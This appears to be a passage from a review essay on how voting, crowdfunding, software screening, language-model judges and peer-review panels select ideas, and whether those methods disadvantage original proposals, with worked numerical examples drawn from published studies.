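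Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, tested how a single vote affects later ones. Over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments on a news site an up-vote or a down-vote as soon as they were posted. About 6,000 of the 101,281 comments in the experiment received a planted vote. UPI (2013) reports that the comments drew more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings. A planted up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase on a low rate, since most people who read a comment don't vote. If 50 out of 1,000 viewers would normally vote a comment up, 66 would do so after a planted up-vote.

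Planted down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers found little sign that planted votes attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that at least part of the effect of planted votes came from people changing their opinions.

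An early sticker in a dot vote resembles a planted up-vote. Dot voters usually can't vote an idea down, so they can correct an undeserved early lead only by putting their stickers on other ideas. The effect may not be the same size in dot voting, however, because people reading comments can up-vote as many as they like, while a student with ten stickers has one fewer for other ideas each time they use one.

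### Does copying hurt original ideas?

None of these researchers measured originality, so the experiments show only that influence changes which songs or comments succeed. A simple model gives some idea of what copying would do to an unusual proposal. Suppose seven colleagues choose between an odd idea and a familiar one by majority rule, and each has the same chance of preferring the odd idea, independently of the others. The odd idea's chance of winning depends on how often the other six copy the first voter:

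| What the other six do | Each has a 30% chance of preferring the odd idea | Each has a 70% chance of preferring it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote by their own taste | 13% | 87% |
| Copy the first voter half the time | 27% | 73% |
| Always copy the first voter | 30% | 70% |

Copying helps whichever idea is less popular, because it gives the first voter's taste more weight and the majority's less. If original ideas usually start out behind, as people's taste for feasible ideas suggests, a visible vote gives them a better chance than a secret one. People usually fear that a bandwagon will do nearly the opposite. This is a weak argument for visible voting, though, because copying also helps dull ideas that few people like. The advantage may also be small in practice. In the music experiment, the songs that independent listeners liked least rarely became hits in any world.

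In the model, the first voter is typical of the group, but Jedrzejewski suspects that people who vote first tend to be confident or natural leaders. If a manager always votes first and everyone follows, a cautious manager would hurt an unusual idea's chances, while one who loves strange ideas would improve them.

Another assumption, which may be wrong, is that people copy a vote for an odd idea as readily as a vote for a familiar one. If early stickers make an idea seem less risky, as Jedrzejewski suggests, they could matter most for odd ideas, which seem riskiest. But voters could also dismiss a lone sticker on an odd idea as one person's eccentricity. An experimenter could test this by placing stickers at random on odd and familiar ideas and comparing the effects.

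### Voting against the worst ideas

Jedrzejewski recommends running dot votes on screens that hide other people's votes. This would prevent copying, but people may still choose badly on their own. Klein and Garcia (2015), in *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons*, tested whether people judge better when they look for bad ideas instead of good ones.

Klein and Garcia asked past and current members of a university research lab to assess 48 ideas for making the lab more productive. An expert committee had already judged the ideas, and 19 were good or excellent according to at least three of its members. The participants were divided into three similar groups of about 20. One group rated every idea from 1 to 5. Members of the second group each had ten "stars" to distribute among the ideas they thought most likely to be excellent, and members of the third each had ten "lemons" for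 the ideas they thought least likely to be. Nobody could see anyone else's answers, and everyone earned money for agreeing with the experts.

| Method | Accuracy | Average minutes per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemons | 0.89 | 24 |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.74 | 75 |
| Stars | 0.62 | 25 |

Accuracy here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen good idea above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. Lemons were the most accurate method and took about a third as long as ratings.

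Klein and Garcia explain that an excellent idea has to be good in every respect, including its benefits and its cost, and few people can judge all of these, whereas one serious flaw is enough to make an idea bad. An accountant can give a lemon to an idea that costs too much, and a scientist can give one to an idea that wouldn't work, without either knowing the other's field. With a limited supply of lemons, people can also skip the ideas they don't understand.

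Distributing ten stars in secret did only slightly better than guessing, which is discouraging for dot voting because placing ten stickers is very similar. But the comparison may be a little unfair to stars. Klein and Garcia tested how well each method separated the 19 good ideas from the other 29, and someone who puts all ten stars on four favourites gives no information about how the remaining good ideas compare with the bad ones. Stars might do better in a test of whether the group's top choice is among the very best. Lemons are poorly suited to that task because they don't distinguish an excellent idea from an acceptable one if neither has an obvious flaw.

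In follow-up experiments on 850 people, Lukumon and Klein (2023), in *Crowd-sourced idea filtering with Bag of Lemons*, found that accuracy depends on how many tokens each person has to spend. A possible explanation is that a group with very few lemons can identify only the most obvious failures, while people with a great many may run out of ideas they are sure about and start guessing, which removes one of the method's main advantages.

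When a group has hundreds of ideas, nobody reads them all. Lykourentzou, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *When Crowds Give You Lemons*, point out that crowds also tend to concentrate on some kinds of idea and neglect others. They combined lemons with a list that was reordered during the vote according to both quality and variety, so that voters saw a wider range of ideas. In a real-world trial, their method removed half of the ideas but kept 94% of the best ones, compared with about 50% if half had been removed at random. It was also faster and more accurate than two established methods.

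Ahmed's dissertation, *Diversity and Novelty* (2019), reports that ranking ideas for variety was a more efficient way to find good ones than traditional majority voting. This is one of the few direct comparisons between voting and an alternative. But a group that switched from voting for favourites to the full method would change both the question on the ballot and the order of the list, so it couldn't tell which change caused any improvement. The results also concern the quality of the ideas that survived, not their originality. A varied list makes people more likely to read an odd idea, but they may still vote against it.

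### Do odd ideas get the lemons?

In principle, voting against the worst ideas could put unusual ones at a severe disadvantage. In the example of five voters and four ideas, suppose each voter gives one lemon to the idea they rank last. O gets three lemons, S2 and S3 get one each, and S1 gets none. O is therefore eliminated first, even though it has the most first-place rankings. A lemon ballot counts only opposition, so the enthusiasm that would save an idea under a champion rule has no effect.

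An idea that is merely strange should survive if people give lemons only for clear flaws, but not if they see strangeness itself as a flaw. The high accuracy Klein and Garcia reported doesn't show which of these voters do, because they were scored against experts, who may have disliked strange ideas too.

In *Comparing Pineapples with Lilikois* (2019), Banken, Seeber and Maier paid 66 crowd workers to assess ideas for virtual-reality apps from a real innovation contest. Each worker saw 30 ideas, five at a time, and could eliminate as many "bad" ones as they liked. Some workers saw a random mixture, and the others saw only entertainment apps. Two of the researchers had already sorted the ideas into good and bad, counting an idea as bad if it was well-worn, uncreative, useless or poorly worked out.

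| | Random mixture | Similar ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad ideas eliminated | 36% | 43% |
| Good ideas eliminated | 28% | 30% |
| Share of good ideas before | 22% | 28% |
| Share of good ideas after | 24% | 33% |

The workers threw out more than a quarter of the good ideas, which the researchers had considered neither worn nor uncreative, and the proportion of good ideas rose by only a few percentage points. So elimination does remove some creative ideas. But Banken and colleagues didn't compare unusual good ideas with ordinary good ones, so the workers may have been just as likely to throw out the ordinary ones.

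Banken and colleagues emphasise that workers who saw similar ideas made the correct decision 51% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. These percentages are hard to interpret because most of the ideas were bad, so a worker who eliminated every idea would have been right more than 70% of the time in either condition. By this measure, the workers' main failing was that they eliminated too few ideas.

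The crowd workers' poor performance doesn't necessarily contradict Klein and Garcia's results. Banken and colleagues report the average accuracy of individual workers, whose errors would partly cancel out if about 20 people's lemons were added together. Klein and Garcia's voters also knew the lab they were trying to improve and were paid for accuracy, while the crowd workers received $3 however well they did. The workers initially saw only the first 100 characters of each description and had to click to read the rest. Such a short preview probably hurts odd ideas most, since familiar ones need less explanation.

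### A structured process for groups

Baer and Zhang recommend changing a group's whole procedure for selecting ideas, not only its ballot. Their 2024 essay proposes a six-step process for finding ideas that are both novel and useful. They designed it to address the obstacles that earlier researchers blamed for groups' mediocre choices, and they say many kinds of selection committees could easily use it.

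Their argument for the process rests on that earlier research, not on a trial of the six steps together. The disappointing results of several of Rietzschel's instructions suggest that the combination may not work even if each step addresses a real obstacle. To test it, researchers could give many groups the same pool of ideas and randomly assign half the groups to the six steps and half to an ordinary vote. Outside judges would need to score the chosen ideas separately for novelty and usefulness, because a process could raise the combined score by making choices more useful even while making them less original.

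## Field studies of crowds voting on ideas

When a company lets employees vote on real proposals, the voters know the business and the winning ideas may get funding. These votes are closer to the situations that worry people about majority selection than laboratory experiments with students are. But companies develop only the ideas they choose, so nobody learns what the rejected ones would have been worth. Researchers therefore usually have to compare one group's choices with another's.

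### Employees and marketers

Over eight weeks, 93 employees of Coloplast, which makes disposable medical equipment, held workshops that produced 99 product ideas, and a designer redrew the sketches in a common style. In *Idea Screening in Engineering Design Using Employee-Driven Wisdom of the Crowds*, Onarheim and Christensen (2011) asked 35 employees who had attended the workshops to vote yes or no online on developing each idea. Separately, seven senior marketers picked by company executives spent a day discussing the ideas and chose 12, which Coloplast turned into development projects.

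The employees' ballot was a form of approval voting, and the average employee said yes to 41 ideas. Each idea received between 1 and 32 votes, and the average was 14.6. The published correlation implies that the marketers' choices averaged about 21 votes and the other ideas about 14. Five of the marketers' 12 choices were also among the employees' 12 favourites, whereas 12 ideas picked at random would typically have included one or two of those favourites.

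The correlation between the employees' votes and the marketers' choices was 0.32, which Onarheim and Christensen describe as low. That is a little harsh, because the marketers only sorted ideas into chosen and not chosen. Even if they had chosen exactly the employees' 12 favourites, the correlation would have been only about 0.6.

Half of the marketers' choices had the support of more than 60% of the employees, so they would have passed under majority rule. But one of the others got only five votes out of 35, and only one of those votes came from the 15 most experienced voters. Coloplast would have dropped that idea under a majority vote of the employees. Onarheim and Christensen did not measure originality, and the ideas are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this one was unusual.

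Employees agreed with one another only weakly. The published reliability figure implies a correlation of about 0.16 between any two employees' votes. Their combined votes still gave a stable ranking, and Onarheim and Christensen estimate that 30 voters would have been enough. A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, because a dislike that most employees share would also affect the ranking consistently.

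Voters' strongest bias was in favour of their own ideas. They supported 81% of the ideas they had worked on and 40% of the rest. Some of this gap may not be bias, since people probably chose to work on ideas they already thought were good. Leaving out votes for people's own ideas did not change how closely the voters agreed with the marketers. Each voter had worked on only about six ideas, so an average idea gained less than one extra vote from its contributors. An idea that 20 voters had worked on could have gained about eight.

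The less experienced employees also gave more votes to ideas with more drawings. Among the experienced employees, this link was weaker (0.19 compared with 0.27) and not statistically significant. Onarheim and Christensen recommend giving experienced voters more weight, but the evidence for this is thin, because with 99 ideas the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. The experienced employees shared seven favourites with the marketers, compared with five for the less experienced employees, but their list of favourites was also longer because of tied votes (16 ideas compared with 14).

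Onarheim and Christensen used the marketers' choices as a benchmark, without treating them as correct, because those were the ideas Coloplast would develop. A company could test its selection by also developing some randomly chosen rejected ideas, but it might need many. If one in 50 rejected ideas would have been a great success, the company would have to develop about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one success.

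### Theatre projects that experts would have turned down

Crowdfunding lets researchers partly avoid this problem, because a crowd may fund projects that experts would have refused. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared the crowd's funding decisions on theatre projects from the largest crowdfunding site with the opinions of a panel of national experts. They chose theatre because they thought crowds and experts might have very different tastes in it.

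There was significant agreement between the crowd and the experts on which projects to fund. When they disagreed, it was far more often because the crowd was willing to fund a project that the experts might not have funded. The projects that only the crowd supported did as well as those that both groups supported, by quantitative and qualitative measures. If experts had controlled all the money, those productions might never have existed, and the decision to reject them would have seemed sound.

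This is good evidence that experts can reject worthwhile projects. It is much weaker evidence about the crowd's mistakes, because a play that the experts loved and the crowd ignored didn't get funded on the site and so has no result to compare. The comparison also shows only that the two groups of funded projects were similar, and it would miss a rare, enormous success unless the sample was very large.

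Crowdfunding also differs from a majority vote because people who dislike a project can't vote against it. If 5,000 people see a proposal for a puppet opera and 150 of them pay for it, the opera can go ahead even though 97% of the people who saw it gave nothing. This is closer to the champion rule, with a higher threshold, than to majority rule. The study therefore supports letting an enthusiastic minority pay for what it wants, but it doesn't show that a majority of the crowd would have chosen the same plays.

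Mollick and Nanda recommend crowdfunding as an addition to expert judgment, because a project that fails with one can still succeed with the other. Suppose experts and crowds each wrongly reject 30% of good projects, and their errors are independent. Only 9% of good projects would then be rejected by both. More bad projects would also get through. If experts and crowds each wrongly accept 20% of bad projects, 36% would be accepted by at least one of them. Since experts and crowds agree to a considerable extent, both effects should be smaller in practice.

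They think the crowd is especially useful when its members will use the result themselves. A theatregoer who buys a ticket in advance shows what they like, and a play's value depends partly on whether people like it. A crowd's enthusiasm for a new heart valve would be much weaker evidence of its value.

### Writing for a known judge

Both studies take the pool of ideas as given, but employees who know that their manager will choose may not submit ideas the manager is likely to dislike. Deniz and Sørensen (2019), in *Organizational vs. Crowd Selection*, call this "taste targeting". People want their ideas to win, so they guess what the judge likes and search for ideas that fit. Guessing is easier if they know who the judge is and if there is only one, and they have more reason to do it if the judge controls their career. The tastes of a crowd of strangers are hard to guess, so people should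 search more widely when a crowd decides. A crowd vote could then increase the variety of ideas in the pool even if the voters have conventional tastes.

Companies rarely assign their selection methods at random, so Deniz and Sørensen tested the argument in two online experiments. In the first, people had eight minutes to think of new uses for drones, with a $30 bonus for each of three winners. Some read that a former marketing director at Amazon would pick the winners, and others that 1,000 randomly selected online shoppers would vote.

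The researchers coded each idea by the drone's function and the object it acted on, such as "delivery" and "food". Most ideas had only these two codes, so two ideas with nothing in common usually differed by four codes. Ideas from the same person differed by an average of 3.85 codes when that person was writing for the shoppers and 3.39 when writing for the expert, a reduction of about 12%. This is equivalent to adding a shared function or object to roughly one pair of ideas in four.

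The second experiment, on sports products, separated the number of judges from what people knew about the judges. The judge was one marketing executive, a group of 100 sporting goods executives, or a group of 100 adults recruited through Facebook. Participants first wrote down as many ideas as they could, then chose up to three to submit.

| Judge | Average difference between one person's ideas |
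| --- | --- |
| One executive | 2.94 |
| 100 executives | 2.96 |
| 100 adults from Facebook | 3.37 |

The 100 executives narrowed people's ideas as much as the single executive did. The narrowing had already happened in the first stage, although participants had been told nobody would judge those ideas. Deniz and Sørensen conclude that people search less widely when they know something about the judges, and that the number of judges matters little.

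If they are right, an ordinary staff vote may not have the benefit they describe. Coloplast's voters were colleagues, and an employee could guess their tastes much as the participants guessed the executives'. To get more variety, a company would have to ask strangers to choose.

However, the executives and the Facebook users differed in more than how much participants knew about them. Participants may have thought that ordinary shoppers like all sorts of things, while executives want products that fit an existing range. Testing a group of 100 customers with detailed profiles would help separate these explanations. The researchers also excluded many participants, mostly for failing to recall how the judging would work. They kept 75 of the 100 people who wrote for the group of executives but only 56 of those who wrote for the single executive. Such uneven exclusions can make groups differ for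 reasons unrelated to the judge.

Varied ideas can still be unoriginal. Someone who suggests using a drone to deliver pizza, film weddings and inspect roofs has offered three very different uses, all of them familiar. The measure also compares only ideas from the same person. If everyone who writes for a crowd suggests the same three uses, the combined pool lacks variety even though each person's list is varied.

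Whether a wider pool of ideas leads to more original choices depends on which ideas the voters pick. Suppose the staff know that their manager loves phone apps, so they submit 20 ideas for apps. If strangers were voting instead, the staff might submit 12 ideas for apps, five for packaging and three for a repair service. A vote for even the most ordinary repair service would give the company a kind of idea it wouldn't otherwise have seen, but the extra variety would make no difference if the strangers voted for the most ordinary app.

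### Suggestions that organisations filter themselves

Organisations can also neglect unusual ideas without holding a vote. *Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) examines how organisations handle suggestions from outsiders. According to the business school INSEAD, the data came from a supplier of crowdsourcing software and covered 922 organisations and more than 105,000 suggestions. The organisations' own staff decided which suggestions to pursue.

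Piezunka and Dahlander used text analysis, among other methods, to estimate how far each suggestion was from what the organisation already did. Greve (2015) summarises the results in *Online Suggestion Boxes*. Organisations were less likely to take up a suggestion if it was distant or if they had received many others. Distance reduced a suggestion's chances most when there were many to read.

For example, suppose an organisation with 50 suggestions adopts 20% of the familiar ones and 10% of the distant ones, while an organisation with 500 adopts 4% and 1%. Both kinds are less likely to be adopted in the larger pool, but distant suggestions fall from half as likely as familiar ones to a quarter as likely.

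INSEAD compares this to coming back from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easy messages first. Many organisations also feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, and as suggestions pile up, the quickest way to meet that quota is to pick the ones that are easy to carry out. Staff may therefore pass over unusual ideas because they lack the time to work out what to do with them, not because they object to them.

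In these organisations, a large pool of ideas put unusual ones at a disadvantage, even though crowdsourcing is supposed to bring them in. Osborn's advice to collect as many ideas as possible could therefore backfire if the people choosing don't have time to read them. INSEAD suggests aiming for perhaps 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone.

The study doesn't compare the staff's choices with a crowd's, so it doesn't show that the crowd should do the choosing as well. A vote would spread the reading over many people, but voters tend to read whatever is at the top of a list. A suggestion can also be distant from an organisation's work without being original. If half of a bank's customers ask it to sell train tickets, the suggestion is distant from banking but is the most common one in the pool.

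The organisations also did not necessarily choose badly. An organisation may lack the skills to carry out a distant suggestion, or may have good reasons to stay out of a new field. It would have had to try some of the neglected suggestions to learn whether it had chosen badly, and an adopted suggestion does not necessarily succeed.

### Likes and remixes on Artbreeder

On some websites, people both vote on one another's work and choose which of it to build on. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on creative work by people and AI, gives an example from the art platform Artbreeder. Across 130,882 "remix lineages", people tended to build on plainer, more familiar pictures, even though remixes of the more novel pictures were more popular, so the crowd seems to have held back its own creativity.

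*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 individual images from 368 "remix parties", an average of about 356 per party. Each party starts with one image from the platform. Users combine it, or any later image in the party, with other images and written instructions, and an AI model produces a new image. Other users can then like the result or remix it.

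The researchers measured novelty by training a model on images from half of the parties and using it to estimate how improbable each image in the other half was. An improbable image may be inventive or just a mess. It may also seem novel because its party started with a strange picture, so the measure doesn't quite match originality, which compares ideas for the same problem.

The table converts the study's coefficients into percentages. Each row shows how an image's likes and later remixes change when one factor increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

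| Increase of one standard deviation in | Likes | Later remixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | +4% | −1% |
| Complexity | no clear effect | −7% |
| Difference from the images it was made from | −1% | +4% |
| Lateness of entry into the party | −21% | −35% |

The preference for remixing less novel images is very slight. Timing matters far more than novelty, presumably because a late image has less time to attract attention. The study's model explains only 9% of the variation in the number of remixes, and Youngblood and colleagues advise caution about that result.

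Images that departed further from their sources received slightly more remixes, so users did not avoid every kind of unusual image. They more clearly avoided complex images, perhaps because simple ones are easier to change. Youngblood and colleagues compare the simple images to the drum breaks that hip-hop producers often sample, which are simple enough to use in almost any song.

The effect behind the other half of the review's claim is also small. Novel images tend to produce novel remixes and get more likes. Multiplying the study's estimates suggests that an image one standard deviation more novel leads to remixes with less than 2% more likes.

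Likes are the closest thing to votes on Artbreeder, and they slightly favoured novelty, which goes against the idea that crowds always vote for the conventional. But remixing a picture takes more work than liking it, and in the laboratory people also became more practical when they expected to carry out an idea themselves. The instructions for the parties may also have discouraged people from remixing novel images, since they ask users to keep some aspect of the original, which is harder when they don't understand the picture.

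Popularity is also the study's only measure of success. Some users may remix familiar themes, such as steampunk scenes, because they know these will be well received. Likes may also partly reflect earlier likes, as they did in the experiments on visible votes. Youngblood and colleagues would also like people to rate the images, which would help show whether a novel picture with many likes was good or merely eye-catching.

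### Letting software read first

A company with thousands of suggestions may use software to discard some before anyone reads them. Bell, Pescher and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* (2024), using 4,191 ideas from 21 contests for companies such as Lufthansa and Volkswagen. In each contest, experts rated the ideas and drew up a shortlist of 12 to 30. The best version of the software could remove 44% of the ideas while losing only 14% of those on the experts' shortlists, compared with the 44% that would have been lost by removing ideas at random.

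Word atypicality, as the researchers call it, was one of the most useful clues. To calculate it, the software counts the words that an idea shares with the other ideas in its contest, divides by the number of different words in all of them together, and subtracts the result from 1. *Smarter Idea Selection* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that experts preferred ideas with low scores. This seems to mean that experts dislike unusual ideas.

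But the formula also gives longer ideas lower atypicality scores. Suppose the other ideas in a contest use 2,000 different words. A short idea with 20 common words scores 0.99. A detailed idea with 100 words, ten of which nobody else uses, scores about 0.96. The detailed idea counts as less atypical even though it is the only one of the two with unusual words. Experts may therefore have preferred properly explained ideas, whether or not they were original.

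The software learned from the experts' shortlists, so it reproduces their tastes and any mistakes. It could also weaken the champion rule used in these contests, which let an expert add a low-rated idea they loved to the shortlist unless other experts vetoed it. Experts can't rescue an idea this way if the software has already discarded it. Bell and colleagues recommend discarding fewer ideas in new fields, where a company may not want to risk missing a breakthrough.

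A company could ask a language model which ideas are novel instead of counting words. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models on pairs of ideas for AI research. One idea in each pair came from a paper that reviewers had praised for its originality. The other came from a paper whose originality reviewers had disputed, or from an AI model that the researchers expected to produce less novel ideas.

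Small changes to the instructions had large effects. In one version, the researchers told the model that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When they left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 56% of the pairs that included an AI-generated idea. Its accuracy fell by 53 percentage points, to below chance. More time to reason and access to related papers helped little. Newer models than the six tested were available in late 2026 and may be more consistent, but a company that relies on a model to judge ideas should still check whether its shortlist changes when it rewords the question.

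A perfectly consistent judge could cause a different problem. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues point out in their review that when many people use the same model to suggest and rank ideas, their choices become correlated. Suppose an inventor takes an odd proposal to 20 companies. If each has an independent 10% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is 88%. If all 20 rely on the same model, and it has a 10% chance of favoring the proposal, the inventor's chance is only 10%, because every company gets the same answer.

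## Field studies of expert panels that score proposals

According to Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, the US government invested more than $95 billion in science in 2021, not counting its own laboratories. It allocated most of this through peer review, in which scientists judge other scientists' proposals. Scientists often complain that review panels prefer safe, incremental work. That could happen because individual reviewers are cautious, or because the method of combining their scores penalizes proposals they disagree about. A funder can quickly change how it combines scores, but that won't do much about cautious reviewers.

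### From scores to a ranking

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, ranks proposals by their average score. Under the procedure that Carson and colleagues described in 2023, two to five reviewers read a proposal closely and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). A panel of about twenty then discusses it, and every member gives an overall score. The NIH averages these overall scores and rounds to one decimal place. It funds the proposal with the best average first and works down the list until the money runs out, departing from the order about 5% of the time.

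Suppose five reviewers score three proposals. From here on, 9 is the best score, as in Carson and colleagues' analysis.

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| B | 9, 9, 6, 3, 3 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| C | 7, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it measures reviewer disagreement. A and B tie, even though two reviewers think B is exceptional and none think A is. C beats both because one reviewer liked it slightly more than the others did. Averaging ignores disagreement here rather than penalising it.

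The scoring scale also penalises divisive proposals when only very high averages win. If every reviewer scores a proposal either 9 or 1, it needs as many supporters as opponents to average 5, but seven supporters for every opponent to average 8. Averaging favoured unfamiliar projects in Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations, where a mistake could raise a score as easily as lower it. On the NIH's scale, by contrast, a mistake can raise the score of a proposal that deserves an 8 by only one point, but can lower it by seven.

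### Which grants the NIH renews

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested whether risky research was penalized in 103,164 cycles of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They studied R01 grants and close equivalents. The R01 is the standard grant for a biomedical scientist who runs a laboratory. When a cycle ends, the scientist can compete for another, and about 45% of the cycles led to a renewal.

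In the latest version of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a scientist's decision, made in advance, to commit effort to a project whose possible outcomes are more widely spread, or less well understood, than those of the alternatives. Nobody can observe that decision directly, so they infer it from the papers that came out of the grant. The table shows how renewal rates in the February 2025 version differed, in percentage points, from those of the middle 80% of grants.

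| Measure | A grant scores high if | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme outcomes | some of its papers attract many citations and others hardly any | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | later researchers cite one of its papers but ignore that paper's references | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | its papers combine keywords in ways that are new for the investigator | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
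| Standing out | its papers combine keywords in ways that no other grant from the same panel does | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the safest tenth gained more than the riskiest tenth lost, so panels seem to reward very safe work more than they punish very risky work. The most disruptive grants did slightly better than the next most disruptive ones.

The comparison controls for the investigator's age, gender, degree, citations and earlier funding, the institution's total NIH funding, the year, the length of the grant, and the institute and panel that reviewed it. Some of the gaps shrank when Azoulay and Greenblatt added controls for the number and quality of the grant's publications, but they didn't disappear. The results are still correlations, and Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim to have measured the effects of risk taking.

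Standing out is the measure closest to originality, because it compares a grant's topics with those of other grants from the same panel. It also has the smallest gap. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately, as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. More novel grants were renewed more often, by about as much as risky grants were renewed less often.

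A new idea can carry little technical risk. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's hypothesis that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was simple to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it inflames the stomach. Sticking with an old idea, on the other hand, can be risky. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) give the example of James Allison, who later shared a Nobel Prize for a line of work that included an antibody against cancer. He kept working on the antibody when clinicians doubted the whole approach and drug companies had lost interest, but the pivoting measure would have counted his persistence as safe.

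Some investigators may not have applied for a renewal, particularly if they had moved on to another subject. But most probably did, because 35.9% of all the grants in the data continued, including any whose holders never applied, and that is close to the 34.5% of renewal applications that succeeded in 2015. Investigators who had announced a change of direction in their original proposals faced about the same penalty for pivoting as the others.

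It is harder to tell whether the penalty is too large. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that it is larger for new investigators and tends to be larger for more novel research. In these cases a panel knows least about a project's potential value, so a funder has the most to learn from trying it. They also found that, among renewed grants, patents tended to cite papers from riskier grants more often, which would make sense if panels had held those grants to a higher standard. But if riskier proposals vary more in promise, those that meet the standard will be better on average, even if panels apply the same standard to every proposal.

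The data include only scientists who had already won a grant, so they leave out any risky proposals that panels turned down the first time, as well as ideas that nobody submitted. In a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme that funds research quickly, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. Shaping research to suit funders resembles the "taste targeting" of employees who write for a known judge.

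Azoulay and Greenblatt had no access to individual reviewers' scores, which the NIH destroys to protect confidentiality. The renewal data therefore can't show whether reviewers disliked risky work or disagreed about it and averaging their scores hurt its chances, though experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

### Caution in individual scores

In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals scored lower just because harsher evaluators chose them.

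The low scores came from individuals, before anyone combined them, so averaging didn't cause them.

The result seems to contradict the NIH data, in which novelty was associated with more renewals, even though both studies measured novelty by new combinations of medical keywords. Timing may explain the difference. Boudreau's evaluators judged proposals for work that nobody had done yet, while the NIH panels judged scientists whose novel ideas had already led to published papers, so the panels may have been rewarding novelty that had worked. The scientists in the NIH data were also well established, with an average of 56 earlier publications. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined European Research Council grants, and Franzoni and Stephan cite it as evidence that early-career researchers with a history of novel research are at a particular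 disadvantage.

Reviewers also appear to pay more attention to a proposal's risks than to its strengths. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, showed reviewers mock comments on proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses that the comments described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores better than the strengths did. More risk-tolerant reviewers did not score differently from the rest, although generally lenient scorers gave higher scores. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders consider reviewers' own record of risk taking when appointing panels, but this may achieve little if tolerance for risk hardly affects scores. Reviewers might respond differently to a real proposal than to someone else's comments on one.

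### Uneven projects against balanced ones

People can be cautious even when they don't score proposals cautiously. Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied a programme at one of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies that sought "transformative, breakthrough innovation" from its own scientists. Twelve teams presented their projects online, in three sessions of four. Employees in the audience scored each project from 1 to 5 on five attributes, and at the end of a session they divided an imaginary $100 among the four projects. The study collected 503 sets of scores, and 61 participants also divided the money.

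The typical conflict was between a project's potential and its practicality. The following two projects are invented, but they show the pattern.

| Attribute | Uneven project | Balanced project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformational potential | 5 | 4 |
| Breadth of application | 5 | 3 |
| Time to first prototype | 2 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 2 | 4 |
| Team | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The evaluators tended to give less money to projects like the first than to projects like the second. The company had told them to count transformational potential three times, and feasibility and the team twice. Under that formula, the first project, though uneven, would score slightly higher, at 3.8 to 3.7. In this case, a weighted average would have favored the bolder project more than the evaluators did.

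One person gives all five scores in a column, so this unevenness differs from disagreement between reviewers. That person sees both the strengths and the weaknesses and decides that the weaknesses matter more. The penalty therefore arises before a panel compares opinions.

The preference for balanced projects may also be sensible. An evaluator might value a project by multiplying its transformational potential by its feasibility, or chance of working, which gives 10 for the uneven project and 16 for the balanced one. Krieger and Nanda accept that the preference can be rational but doubt that it suits early-stage innovation, where rare successes matter most. They have no data on how the projects turned out. The money was imaginary, so real committees may be even more cautious.

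### Criticism spreads more easily than praise

Reviewers who see one another's scores can change their own before the scores are averaged. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues tested this in two grant competitions, in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects. After scoring a project, evaluators saw scores supposedly from other reviewers, which the researchers had randomly set higher or lower than the evaluators' own. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones more than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

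This can turn a harmless disagreement into a disadvantage. Suppose the reviewers of proposal B compare their scores of 9, 9, 6, 3 and 3. If the two supporters each drop two points and the two opponents each rise one, the scores become 7, 7, 6, 4 and 4. B's average falls from 6.0 to 5.6, while A stays at 6.0 because its reviewers already agree. The final calculation treats both proposals the same way, but the discussion has already lowered B's scores.

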